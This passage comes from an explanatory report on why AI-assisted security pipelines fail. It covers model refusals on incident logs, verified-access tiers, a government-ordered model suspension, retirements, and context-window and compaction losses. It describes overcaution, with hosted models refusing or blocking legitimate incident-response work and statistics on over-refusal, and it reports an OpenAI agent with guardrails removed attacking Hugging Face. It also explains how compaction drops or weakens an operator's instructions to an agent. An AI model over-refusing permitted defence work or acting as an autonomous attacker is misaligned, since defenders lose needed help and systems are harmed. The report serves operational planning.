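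A simple search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets they contained, such as passwords and access tokens, while decoding the traffic with the right key found four times as many. A team that relied on the simple search could have left many stolen credentials in use. GLM-5.2's decoding was also easy to check, because a wrong key usually produces gibberish, but its judgements about which actions were decoys would have been much harder to verify.

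Running the model locally also meant that the working credentials in the logs never left Hugging Face's systems. A team might choose a local model for this reason even if no provider ever blocked its requests.

### Whether the blocks caused a delay

It is unclear how much time Hugging Face lost. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) says the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but not by how much. Hugging Face says its analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but that compares work with a language model to work without one. It leaves out the time the team spent on blocked requests and on setting up a replacement.

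Hugging Face published its disclosure on Thursday, July 16, and said that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Before publishing, it had tried the hosted models, switched to GLM-5.2 and reconstructed the attack. The search for a usable model therefore took at most a few days, and may have taken only an hour.

The effect on the attack itself was probably small. A Hugging Face manager told CNBC that the company contained the attack very quickly with GLM-5.2. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* contrasts this with the view of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He studied the reports by OpenAI and outside investigators and found no evidence that open models had provided significant defence in real time. ChinaTalk concludes that the team used GLM-5.2 mostly to investigate afterwards. A slow investigation can still do harm, because a stolen password remains useful to an attacker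 until someone learns that it needs replacing.

Other companies could lose more time than Hugging Face, which works with open models every day and has the hardware to run them. A typical company might first have to rent servers, install a model and get permission to use it. Applying to a provider for special access also takes time. By July 21, OpenAI had added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations fewer restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). That was at least five days after the blocks. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argues in Republic World's *AI vs AI* that defenders need capable tools within hours or even minutes of an attack.

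### The argument about a "safety penalty"

Bianco argues more generally that most security teams depend on a few providers because they can't afford to build and run a leading model themselves. Each time a guardrail stops legitimate work, an analyst has to do that work by hand, which he calls the safety penalty. Attackers avoid it by choosing an open model with fewer restrictions or by stripping the safety training out of one. In his view, the penalty used to be worth accepting because hosted models were so much better, but open models have closed most of the gap while the guardrails on the newest hosted models have tightened.

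He concludes that a security team should have the final say over what its AI may do, which he calls operational sovereignty. In practice, the team would track how often models refuse and either keep a substitute ready or use a model that doesn't refuse. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in this question, but the practical advice doesn't depend on that.

Some of the argument is overstated. OpenAI had deliberately removed the guardrails from the attacking agent at Hugging Face for the test, so the case isn't evidence of what ordinary criminals can do. Bianco writes that the adversary bears none of the penalty, but some attackers have had to switch models, which is a burden, though perhaps a small one. Cisco Talos' own analysis of criminals' prompt logs includes one who had to change models to finish a task, and Bianco mentions state-backed hackers who moved to models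 on their own machines after providers banned them.

There is also some tension in Bianco's claim about open models. If they are nearly as good as hosted ones, guardrails on hosted models matter less, because defenders and attackers can both switch to open models with little loss. If hosted models are still well ahead, their guardrails hinder defenders more but also protect more against attackers. The argument against guardrails is therefore strongest where a defender can't easily run an open model but an attacker can. Bianco makes a reasonable case that many companies are in this position, but he doesn't measure how many.

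Hugging Face draws a more limited conclusion, although it hosts open models and so has more to gain than most from their success. It states in its disclosure that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It recommends that, before an incident, defenders choose and test a capable model they can run themselves. On X, co-founder Clement Delangue went further and called for all defenders to have more powerful models without restrictions.

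Outside commentators disagreed too. In the AsiaOne report, the security consultant Lukasz Olejnik says that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage when attackers have capable models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, would keep the guardrails but give different customers different levels of access. His proposal would help a company that had registered in advance, but not one that discovered the restriction during an attack.

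This disagreement doesn't affect the practical problem for a pipeline. The providers would have blocked Hugging Face's logs even if its protection against prompt injection had been perfect.

### Why blocks come in clusters

A classifier that blocks few requests on average can still block a very high share of them during an incident. Classifiers flag text that resembles an attack. Most alerts involve routine administration and contain little such text, but the records of an intrusion are full of attack commands and exploit code.

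The published figures are not directly comparable, but they are consistent with a large difference. Anthropic expected fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions to trigger the fallback. In the benchmark by Saebo and colleagues, filters stopped or rerouted about 5,590 of the 9,030 requests to closed models, or 62%. That share is high partly because a third of the requests were for exploits, which providers have good reason to block. But Claude Opus 5.5 also failed to help with nearly half of the safe requests in one part of the study.

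The made-up company shows how this looks in practice. Suppose that its provider blocks 60% of the calls that concern real attacks and 0.1% of all others. Now suppose that on one day the company also investigates an intrusion, which takes another 2,000 calls full of attack text:

| Calls | Number | Blocked | Share blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms | 49,900 | 50 | 0.1% |
| Real attacks | 100 | 60 | 60% |
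| All calls on a normal day | 50,000 | 110 | 0.2% |
| Investigation | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
| All calls on the day of the investigation | 52,000 | 1,310 | 2.5% |

The dashboard shows that 99.8% of all calls succeed on a normal day. On the day of the investigation, 97.5% still succeed, even though the investigation has practically stopped.

An average block rate also misleads anyone who assumes that blocks are independent. If blocks hit 0.2% of calls at random, the chance of losing three or more of the five calls on a particular attack would be about one in ten million. But in this example, a real attack loses three of its five calls on average. Blocks also persist within a conversation, which makes the clustering worse, because one flagged script can stop every later step that includes it.

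Longer requests are more likely to be blocked. Suppose that 2% of the events in a log of 17,000 contain text that the classifier would flag, that they are scattered at random, and that one flagged event blocks the whole request. If the team sends 100 events at a time, each request has a 0.98^100, or about 13%, chance of getting through, so about 23 of the 170 requests succeed. With ten events at a time, about 82% succeed, but the team has to make 1,700 requests. Real attack text tends to occur in bursts, so more requests would get through than in this example.

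Splitting the log mainly lets the model analyze the harmless events. In this example, all 340 events with attack text remain in blocked requests however small the pieces are, and investigators most need to understand those events. Removing the attack text before sending the log, as some teams might do to guard against hidden instructions, would also keep the model from analyzing that evidence.

A second hosted model may fail on the same material. Hugging Face refers to the guardrails of several "providers", although the summaries of its timeline name only Anthropic's models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also had protections designed to block cyber work at the time, according to AsiaOne. If two providers each block 60% of the calls in an investigation, 36% of the calls fail at both if the blocks are independent, but 60% do if both providers block the same calls, in which case the second provider doesn't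 help. A team can measure the overlap by sending both providers the records of a past intrusion. A test with ordinary alerts would miss the problem. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns teams not to assume that their incident-response tools will work on real attacker material.

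## Losing access by identity, contract or government order

A classifier evaluates one request at a time. Other rules depend on who the customer is, what its contract allows or which model it calls, and a change in one of these can affect every request the customer sends.

### How verified access works

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that check a customer's identity outside the prompt and relax their security filters for those who pass. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for the company's scheme, describes three tiers:

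| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

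Applicants for Defense Access prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they use protections such as multi-factor authentication. Red teams, which attack their own organisation or a client to test it, must also provide evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier.

The made-up company would need only Defense Access. Anthropic says alert triage requires no approval, but the fourth call on each alert examines a suspicious file, which is malware analysis.

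Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked one morning and approved three hours later. The newsletter suggests that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published research or conference talks. If so, an analyst whose employer keeps its incidents confidential might have had a harder time. This is only one account, and it predates the tiers Anthropic introduced in October.

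Some work remains off limits in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent. An email from Anthropic (2026) to a customer adds ransomware development to the list. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a verdict format that asks for the model's reasoning could still trigger the "reasoning_extraction" category, even for an approved customer. It covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, so a team using Fable 5.1 would have to switch to a covered model to benefit.

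In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which it describes as a framework based on identity and trust (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the company wants to use objective criteria, including strong identity checks, so that small organisations can qualify as well as large ones.

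OpenAI gave customers in the highest tiers fewer blocks and a different model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had fine-tuned for security work. *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that in May, individuals could verify themselves online and companies applied through an OpenAI representative, while the successor model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was available by invitation only. The current tiers include Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

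### What can go wrong after approval

Verified users still complain that the same request may get a detailed answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal on a third, according to *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report that draws on TechCrunch. The report doesn't give the number of users or requests. The inconsistency could come from randomness in the model's output or changes to the filters, and users can't easily tell which.

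Anthropic's help page for the programme supports the basic complaint, warning that approved users may still see refusals and blocks on permitted work. The email to a customer gives a form for reporting them. Reporting a block helps Anthropic improve its filters but is unlikely to get an analysis finished during an intrusion.

Approval also creates new ways to lose access. In Anthropic's developer console, an administrator has to assign the programme to particular workspaces, and every administrator of the organisation counts towards the limit of 75 or 25 users. If the organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose verified access until the number of users is back within the limit. A company at its limit could therefore cut off its whole red team by adding one more administrator.

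Many pipelines identify themselves to a provider with an API key, a secret string sent with each request. Defense Access accepts such keys only if they expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it won't accept them at all. Programs will instead have to obtain short-lived credentials from the company's identity system. If a team misses the deadline, its workspace becomes inactive in the programme. Its calls may still go through with the ordinary filters, so the team could first see more blocked requests rather than a credentials error.

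Companies that run security operations for others need a second approval for each service they offer. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, and it can remove companies that serve customers without approval.

The conditions for access also change. In April, Anthropic's application form at the time, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose agreements prevented Anthropic from storing their data. By July, API customers with such agreements could set up a separate workspace with storage turned on. The current rules allow some of them to take part without doing so.

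Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's verified access at any time if it decides, at its sole discretion, that activity violates its policies. Suspending the whole account would be worse because the customer would also lose the models that need no verification. Well-documented cases of this happening to honest security researchers are hard to find, so there is little basis for estimating the risk.

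### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best-documented loss of access to a whole model began three days after Fable 5 launched. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It had to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported that night that the Commerce Department had issued the directive under national-security export controls.

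CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national* points out that the directive didn't order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. A company can know that a customer has an American billing address without knowing the citizenship of the employee who is typing. With an automated pipeline, it isn't obvious whose nationality matters, because a program sends the request and several people may read the result.

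The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the administration feared that hostile actors could get around the models' guardrails. Anthropic understood the concern to be about one technique, essentially asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws.

Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the bypass was narrow, that it had revealed only minor vulnerabilities and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It added that if every developer had to withdraw a model over such a finding, new releases would essentially halt across the industry. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

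Anthropic's later tests support the narrower part of this argument. In the single case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a vulnerability, all eight other models tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only the reported technique. Officials may have worried that a way around the safeguards for one task would lead to others. The letter didn't explain their reasoning, so outsiders can't judge how strong their case was.

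Access to the models was restored in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it on those platforms.

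Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the government withdrew the order after 18 days. Anthropic says the restored service has a new classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A team that had measured its block rate before June 12 would have needed to measure it again.

The damage to security pipelines was probably limited, since few teams could have come to depend on a model within three days. The same order would do far more harm if it applied to a model that teams had used for a year. In the made-up company, a pipeline with no substitute model would leave 180,000 alerts unexamined over 18 days, about 360 of them from real attacks.

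### Whether another model from the same provider would have helped

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a pipeline that switched from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 could have continued that evening. Mythos 5 could not have served as a backup because the order covered it too.

Switching models may also take more than changing the model name. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for aliases, routing rules and fallback settings that still pointed to the suspended models. An alias is a name such as "latest" that stands for whichever model the provider or the company has chosen. A pipeline that automatically adopts new models could have moved to Fable 5 without anyone deciding to use it. The article also advised checking whether customer contracts and data rules permit the substitute. It is better to check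 this before an outage.

Opus 4.8 was a good enough backup because the government had acted against specific models. It would not help if a customer lost its account or if an order covered everything the provider sells. Such an order is plausible, since the Department of Defense had designated Anthropic as a whole a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, according to Bove.

A second American provider is not fully independent of the first. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A company that planned to switch from Anthropic's newest model to OpenAI's could have found both restricted.

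### A contract dispute between suppliers

A team can also lose access to a model because of a dispute between other companies. On August 14, 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed cut-off date of November 12. OpenAI's contract let it cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them.

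The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended access on November 12 itself without giving a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2 the companies announced a new agreement. It adds protections on how customers may use the models and their output, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). The tool, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family.

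OpenAI said in August that it would give Cursor no future models, and it released GPT-6 Astra in September, so Cursor users apparently waited about three months for it. Those who planned ahead may also have spent time on a migration that turned out to be unnecessary.

The suggested workaround was for users to connect their own OpenAI account to Cursor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that this wouldn't have worked for background agents, automations or the command-line tool. A team would use those features in a pipeline that checks code for vulnerabilities overnight.

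### Scheduled retirements

Providers also routinely withdraw old models. OpenAI is removing GPT-5, o3 and several related models from its API on December 11, 2026, after six months' notice. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), requests to these models will then return an error, and customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. A team that has trained one of them on its past alerts will have to repeat that work on another model.

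Since December 1, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The calling program keeps working, but its answers, speed and cost may change. An error would prompt the team to test the new model. Without one, the team keeps using detection rules and thresholds tuned on the old model's answers until someone notices that the results have changed.

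Preparing completely is hard even with six months' notice. On November 13, OpenAI listed GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by December 1 it recommended GPT-6.2 Sol. A team that had finished its tests early had tested a model that was no longer the recommended replacement. The new models also reject some settings that GPT-5 accepted, so changing only the model's name can produce a different error.

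A replacement model can also cost more. GPT-5 mini costs $0.25 per million input tokens, and its recommended replacement costs $1.00. If the made-up company's 50,000 daily calls averaged 2,000 input tokens each, its daily input bill would rise from $25 to $100.

Analysts who work in a chat window face a separate retirement schedule. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on December 23 and says it will generally retire models that are two generations old. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes a user who calls it the only model usable for cybersecurity research. One complaint doesn't show that the newer models are worse at this work, but a replacement can score higher on general tests and still block more of a security team's requests.

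### Why a retry can't restore access

These events gave customers very different amounts of time to react:

| Event | Notice to customers | Duration | What customers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation exceeds its limit of verified users | None promised | Until it is back within the limit | Verified access in every workspace |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | About 18 days, or 14 for some Mythos 5 users | Two models, for everyone |
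| OpenAI's dispute with Cursor's owner | 76 days | Cut-off never took effect | New OpenAI models in one tool, for about three months |
| Retirement of GPT-5 and o3 | Six months | Permanent | Named models and their fine-tuned versions |
| Rerouting of Gemini 2.5 | At least 18 days | Permanent | The original models, though requests still succeed |

A retry works when the failure is temporary. If a busy server drops 2% of requests at random, the chance that it drops the same request twice is 0.04%. But if a provider has withdrawn the model, every attempt fails. With three retries per call, the made-up company would send 200,000 requests a day to a disabled model and complete no analysis. Rewording the prompt wouldn't help, because the withdrawal doesn't depend on the prompt's content.

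A program that retries every error as if it were temporary may also hold alerts in a queue for hours, when the only useful step is to switch models or tell a person. Requests to the Gemini models all succeed, so they never trigger a retry.

Restoring access requires a change outside the pipeline. An administrator can remove a few users within minutes, but Fable 5 returned only after Anthropic trained a new classifier and the Commerce Department lifted its controls.

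## Running out of context, and losing information before the limit

A model that is available and doesn't refuse a request can still fail because the evidence is too long for it. A team can often predict this before sending the request by comparing the input's length with the model's context window. But a model can also miss or lose information well before the window is full, and the team can't predict when that will happen from length alone.

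### What has to fit in the window

The window has to hold everything in a call:

instructions + history + tool output + reasoning + answer ≤ context window

The space for evidence is smaller than the advertised context window, because the window must also hold the output and fixed text such as standing instructions and tool descriptions. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) subtracts the fixed text and the tokens reserved for output, and calls the remainder the effective budget.

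Suppose an agent investigating an intrusion has a window of 200,000 tokens. Its instructions and tool descriptions take up 20,000, and the team reserves 16,000 for the final reasoning and answer. If each step (one search and its results) adds 4,000 tokens, the number of steps that fit is

(200,000 − 20,000 − 16,000) / 4,000 = 41

The agent resends the whole history at every step, so the model reads far more text than the window holds. The first request contains 20,000 tokens, the second 24,000 and the 41st 180,000. Together they contain

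41 × 20,000 + 4,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 40) = 820,000 + 3,280,000 = 4,100,000 tokens

By then the agent has collected only 164,000 tokens of searches and results. The total number of tokens processed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so 82 steps in a larger window would take 14.9 million tokens, or 3.6 times as many. Providers often charge less for repeated text they have stored, but it takes up just as much of the window.

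Reaching 41 steps also depends on each search returning a modest amount of text. If the first search returns 150,000 tokens of log lines, the agent has room for only three ordinary steps after it.

### Four ways to reach the limit

An input longer than the window produces an error, so the program knows that no analysis took place.

A model can also stop partway through an answer while the context window still has plenty of space. Each request to Anthropic's API sets a maximum length for the answer, and the model stops there with the stop reason "max_tokens". If a team sets a low maximum to control costs, it might receive only the first 30 of 50 stolen credentials. Raising the maximum solves this. If the answer is cut off in the middle of a tool request, the program can't run that request, and Anthropic tells developers to repeat the call with a higher maximum.

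When the answer fills the window, the stop reason is "model_context_window_exceeded". Raising the maximum doesn't help because no space is left, so the program has to shorten the input. Anthropic presents this stop reason as a convenience that lets a program request the longest possible answer without counting its input. But in a security pipeline that does this, more evidence leaves less space for the answer. With 195,000 tokens of input in a 200,000-token window, the model has 5,000 tokens left to reason about the incident and report on it.

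Information loss is hardest to notice when software between the pipeline and the model silently trims the input, for example by dropping the oldest messages or passing on only the first part of a file. A team can discover the loss only by comparing the text it meant to send with the text the software sent.

A request can also fail below the advertised limit. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to send 320,000 tokens to GPT-5.4-mini, which has a 400,000-token window. OpenAI's API consistently returned errors, so they used 220,000 instead. A team should therefore test a model at the length it plans to use.

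### Splitting a log into pieces

The log of the Hugging Face intrusion records about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Assuming 400 tokens per action, it contains about 7 million tokens, far more than a context window of 1 million tokens can hold. If the team reserves 100,000 tokens of that window for everything else, it has to split the log into eight pieces of up to 2,250 actions each. If the agent with the 200,000-token window instead searched the log step by step, reading ten actions per step, its window would fill up after only 410 actions, or 2.3% of the log.

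Splitting can separate two events that only make sense together. Suppose the attacker steals a password in action 2,000 and logs in with it in action 2,500. If these fall in different pieces, the first report describes a theft with no known consequence, and the second covers a login that looks legitimate because the password is valid. Both reports are accurate, but neither shows how the attacker got in. A further call can search all eight reports for connections, but it will find this one only if the second report mentions the login, which is unlikely when the login looks legitimate.

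For two events 500 actions apart, the chance that a boundary falls between them is about 500 in 2,250, or 22%. The team can keep such pairs together by starting each piece with the last 500 actions of the previous one, which raises the number of pieces from eight to ten. The overlap doesn't help with events further apart, such as a password stolen on Thursday and used on Saturday.

Grouping similar actions can also shorten a log. According to Schneier, Hugging Face sorted the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters, an average of fewer than three actions each. If 400 tokens were enough to describe each cluster, the log would shrink to 2.5 million tokens and fit into three pieces.

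Leaving out the attacker's failed actions would shorten the log a great deal, since Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, but it would also remove evidence of what the attacker was looking for. Hugging Face found that the failed attempts together gradually led the agent to a path that worked.

### Searching for the relevant parts

With retrieval, the pipeline searches the log and gives the model only the parts that match a question. This uses much less context than reading the whole log, and the log can be any length.

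When the model reads only what a search retrieves, it never sees evidence that the search misses. Hugging Face's simple search, for example, missed secrets the attacker had encoded. Retrieval also requires someone to know what to look for. An analyst who suspects a stolen password can search for logins, but can't search for a technique they haven't thought of. If the search returns only the best 20 matches, the model may also assume there are no others.

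Splitting has different weaknesses, so each method can make up for the other's. Reading the whole log in eight pieces can reveal an unexpected technique, and searching for every appearance of one account can then connect events that fell in different pieces.

### Replacing the history with a summary

Compaction replaces earlier conversation and tool output with a shorter summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) lists several widely used tools that rely on it, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most tools trigger it when the context window is 90–95% full. The tool prompts a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far, then starts a fresh context with the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.

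If the summary takes 8,000 tokens, the 41-step agent has room for another 39 steps. The agent can repeat compaction as often as necessary, so an investigation no longer has a fixed length limit.

But *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that a summary is both the agent's only remaining record of the history it replaced and the source for the next summary. If the first summary omits an event, later ones can't restore it unless the agent comes across it again. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that a reader of the summary can't detect the omission either.

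A small omission can change the meaning of the evidence. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that every destructive command the attacking agent sent to the company's cloud services included the setting "DryRun=True", which simulates a command without carrying it out. If a summary correctly included the attacker's commands to delete cloud resources but left out this setting, the next model might report damage that never happened.

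Salle and colleagues tested how much compaction harms performance on long tasks, such as reproducing a research paper's results or rebuilding a program from scratch. The agent compacted its context when it reached a set length, which they varied from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At 160,000 tokens, the OpenAI models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. At 380,000, the models they could compare averaged no more than two compactions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about 1 million tokens, each performed about equally well at every length. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on the research task at the shortest length and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

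They also compared five ways of compacting. None clearly beat an ordinary summary by the model itself, and some did worse. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the research task fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18, while Opus 4.6 was unaffected. A team considering a cheaper summariser should therefore test it with its own main model. The samples were small, with two runs for each task and setting.

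Salle and colleagues argue that compaction does less harm than usual on such benchmarks, because the agent's work stays on disk, where the agent can reread it. A security agent has some of the same protection if the raw log stays available and the agent saves its findings to a file as it works, but compaction can still erase a conclusion that exists only in the conversation.

### Accuracy falls before the window is full

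A request that fits in the context window can still be too long for the model to use well. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models were most accurate when it came first or last and least accurate when it was in the middle. The paper also tested whether models could find the value for a given key in a long JSON file. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), a follow-up on questions that need several separate facts, reports that no model did equally well at every position in either of these tests.

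Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested how input length affects 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main experiments kept the question and answer the same and changed only the amount of surrounding text. Performance fell as the input grew. Chroma makes a database for retrieval, so it has an interest in showing that models do better with less text, but it published its code so that others can repeat the tests.

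Accuracy fell faster when the question had less in common with the passage that answered it. It also fell when the text contained distractors, which are passages on the same topic that don't answer the question. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and a distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. Logs contain many similar near matches, such as thousands of failed logins around one successful login to the same account. When distractors were present, Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

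Chroma's most practical comparison used 306 questions about long chat histories. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, while shortened versions with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did significantly better with the short versions. Letting the models reason before answering helped with both versions but did not close the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 once replied that the history didn't include the dates needed to answer, although they were there. In a security pipeline, the same mistake could lead a model to report that a log contains no earlier login by the attacker when it does.

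The two studies disagree about position. Chroma placed a fact at 11 positions and found no notable difference in accuracy. Its test involved finding one planted sentence in unrelated text, which is probably easier than choosing among documents that all look relevant. *Make Position Uninformative* (November 2026) argues that position still affects accuracy, and traces the effect to training data. Developers often build training examples with a search engine that ranks its results, so the model learns to treat position as a clue. Position would carry no information if the relevant document were equally likely to appear anywhere in an example. The paper also argues that users can count on only the accuracy at the worst position. This is a sensible standard for log analysis, since nobody knows in advance where the decisive line will be.

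The compaction experiments offer indirect evidence about more recent models. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did no worse when their context grew to 380,000 tokens than when the agent compacted it at 160,000, which suggests that they cope well with long histories of their own work. However, an agent that compacts later reads longer inputs but loses less to summaries, and these two effects could have offset each other. The test didn't go beyond 380,000 tokens, so it provides no evidence about a 900,000-token piece of a log. Models released since then may do better.

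### Finding one fact and reasoning over many

A model that reliably finds one line in a long log may still be unable to answer a question about the whole log. Salle and colleagues cite an agent built on GPT-5 that compacted its context and scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research test, but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. Part of this gap probably comes from compaction, since a short summary can't preserve every line. The comparison therefore doesn't separate weak reasoning from missing information, but it does show that a good score for finding facts is a poor predictor of performance on questions about the whole input.

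Some questions in a security investigation, such as which account the attacker used first, may depend on a single line of the log. Others, such as which accounts logged in from two countries within an hour, require comparing each login with others. The 17,600 actions form about 155 million pairs, and when the log is split into eight pieces, only 12.5% of those pairs have both actions in the same piece. Nearby events are more likely than average to share a piece, but no single call can check every link.

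Ordinary software handles such comparisons well. A database query for logins from two countries gives an exact answer however long the log is, if the records are complete and the query is correct. The model only has to write the query and interpret the result. Recursive language models, which Salle and colleagues describe as an alternative to compaction, apply the same idea more generally. The long input stays outside the context window, and the model writes code to inspect it and calls itself on selected parts. With GPT-5, this approach did better than the compacting agent.

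### How a shorter history loses an instruction

An agent's history contains instructions as well as evidence. An analyst might begin an investigation by writing, "Don't isolate the payroll server until I confirm that its backup has finished." Santos-Grueiro distinguishes three ways software can damage such an instruction when shortening the history.

- Eviction removes the instruction entirely.
- Semantic weakening leaves a version that permits more than the original, such as "isolate the payroll server when appropriate".
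- Misbinding attaches the instruction to the wrong object. For example, the agent might apply it to the mail server, which leaves the payroll server unprotected.

*Ghost in the Context* considers an outsider who floods an agent with long content, but also notes that long tool outputs and routine conversation create the same pressure without an attacker.

Santos-Grueiro tested this by replaying records of agent runs from two toolkits, AutoGen and OpenHands. The AutoGen records came from 90 customer service tasks and provided 1,672 moments at which the agent called its model. The OpenHands records came from five programming tasks and provided 324. At each moment, the test placed a policy either in a protected part of the prompt or in an early message. It then varied how large the history was compared with the space available. The table shows how often the policy survived intact:

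| How the software shortens the history | Where the policy was | History fills half the space | History fills all the space | History is twice the space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoGen, token limit | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | Early message | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, message buffer | Early message | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| AutoGen, keeps the beginning and end | Early message | 43% | 15% | 1% |
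| OpenHands, drops old messages | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, drops old messages | Early message | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summarises | Early message | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Among the settings that failed to preserve the policy, the OpenHands summariser weakened it and the others removed it. Two other settings kept every policy, but only by exceeding the space limit. Misbinding had the weakest evidence of the three failures.

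The results show what happens when a history outgrows its available space, but not how often this occurs. In the original runs, the history filled at most 4.4% of that space in AutoGen and 11.3% in OpenHands. Santos-Grueiro added the policies for the test, so the records don't show how often real developers leave an important rule in an early message.

### How often summaries omit instructions

Tools already instruct the model to include constraints when it compacts its context. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the Codex prompt, which instructs the model to include "important context, constraints, or user preferences" but also to be concise.

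Wang and colleagues measured how well summaries preserve what they call side constraints, which limit how an agent does a task without changing its goal. They inserted constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens and compacted them with several methods. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. They built many of the histories by joining separate conversations, which may make constraints easier to lose, and most of the summarising models were open. GPT-5.4-mini's retention ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. The problem also occurred outside artificial histories, with no method keeping more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects.

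Salle and colleagues found much lower losses in 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent. Of the 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, 19% were missing from the next summary. Dividing the instructions by type helps reconcile the two results. Descriptions of what to build were missing only 6.2% of the time, and Wang and colleagues excluded these because they define the task. The loss was 35.9% for instructions about how to work and 36.8% for instructions about what to leave alone. The order not to isolate the payroll server belongs to the last group. A language model judged which instructions had survived, and a different judge put the overall loss at 24.5%.

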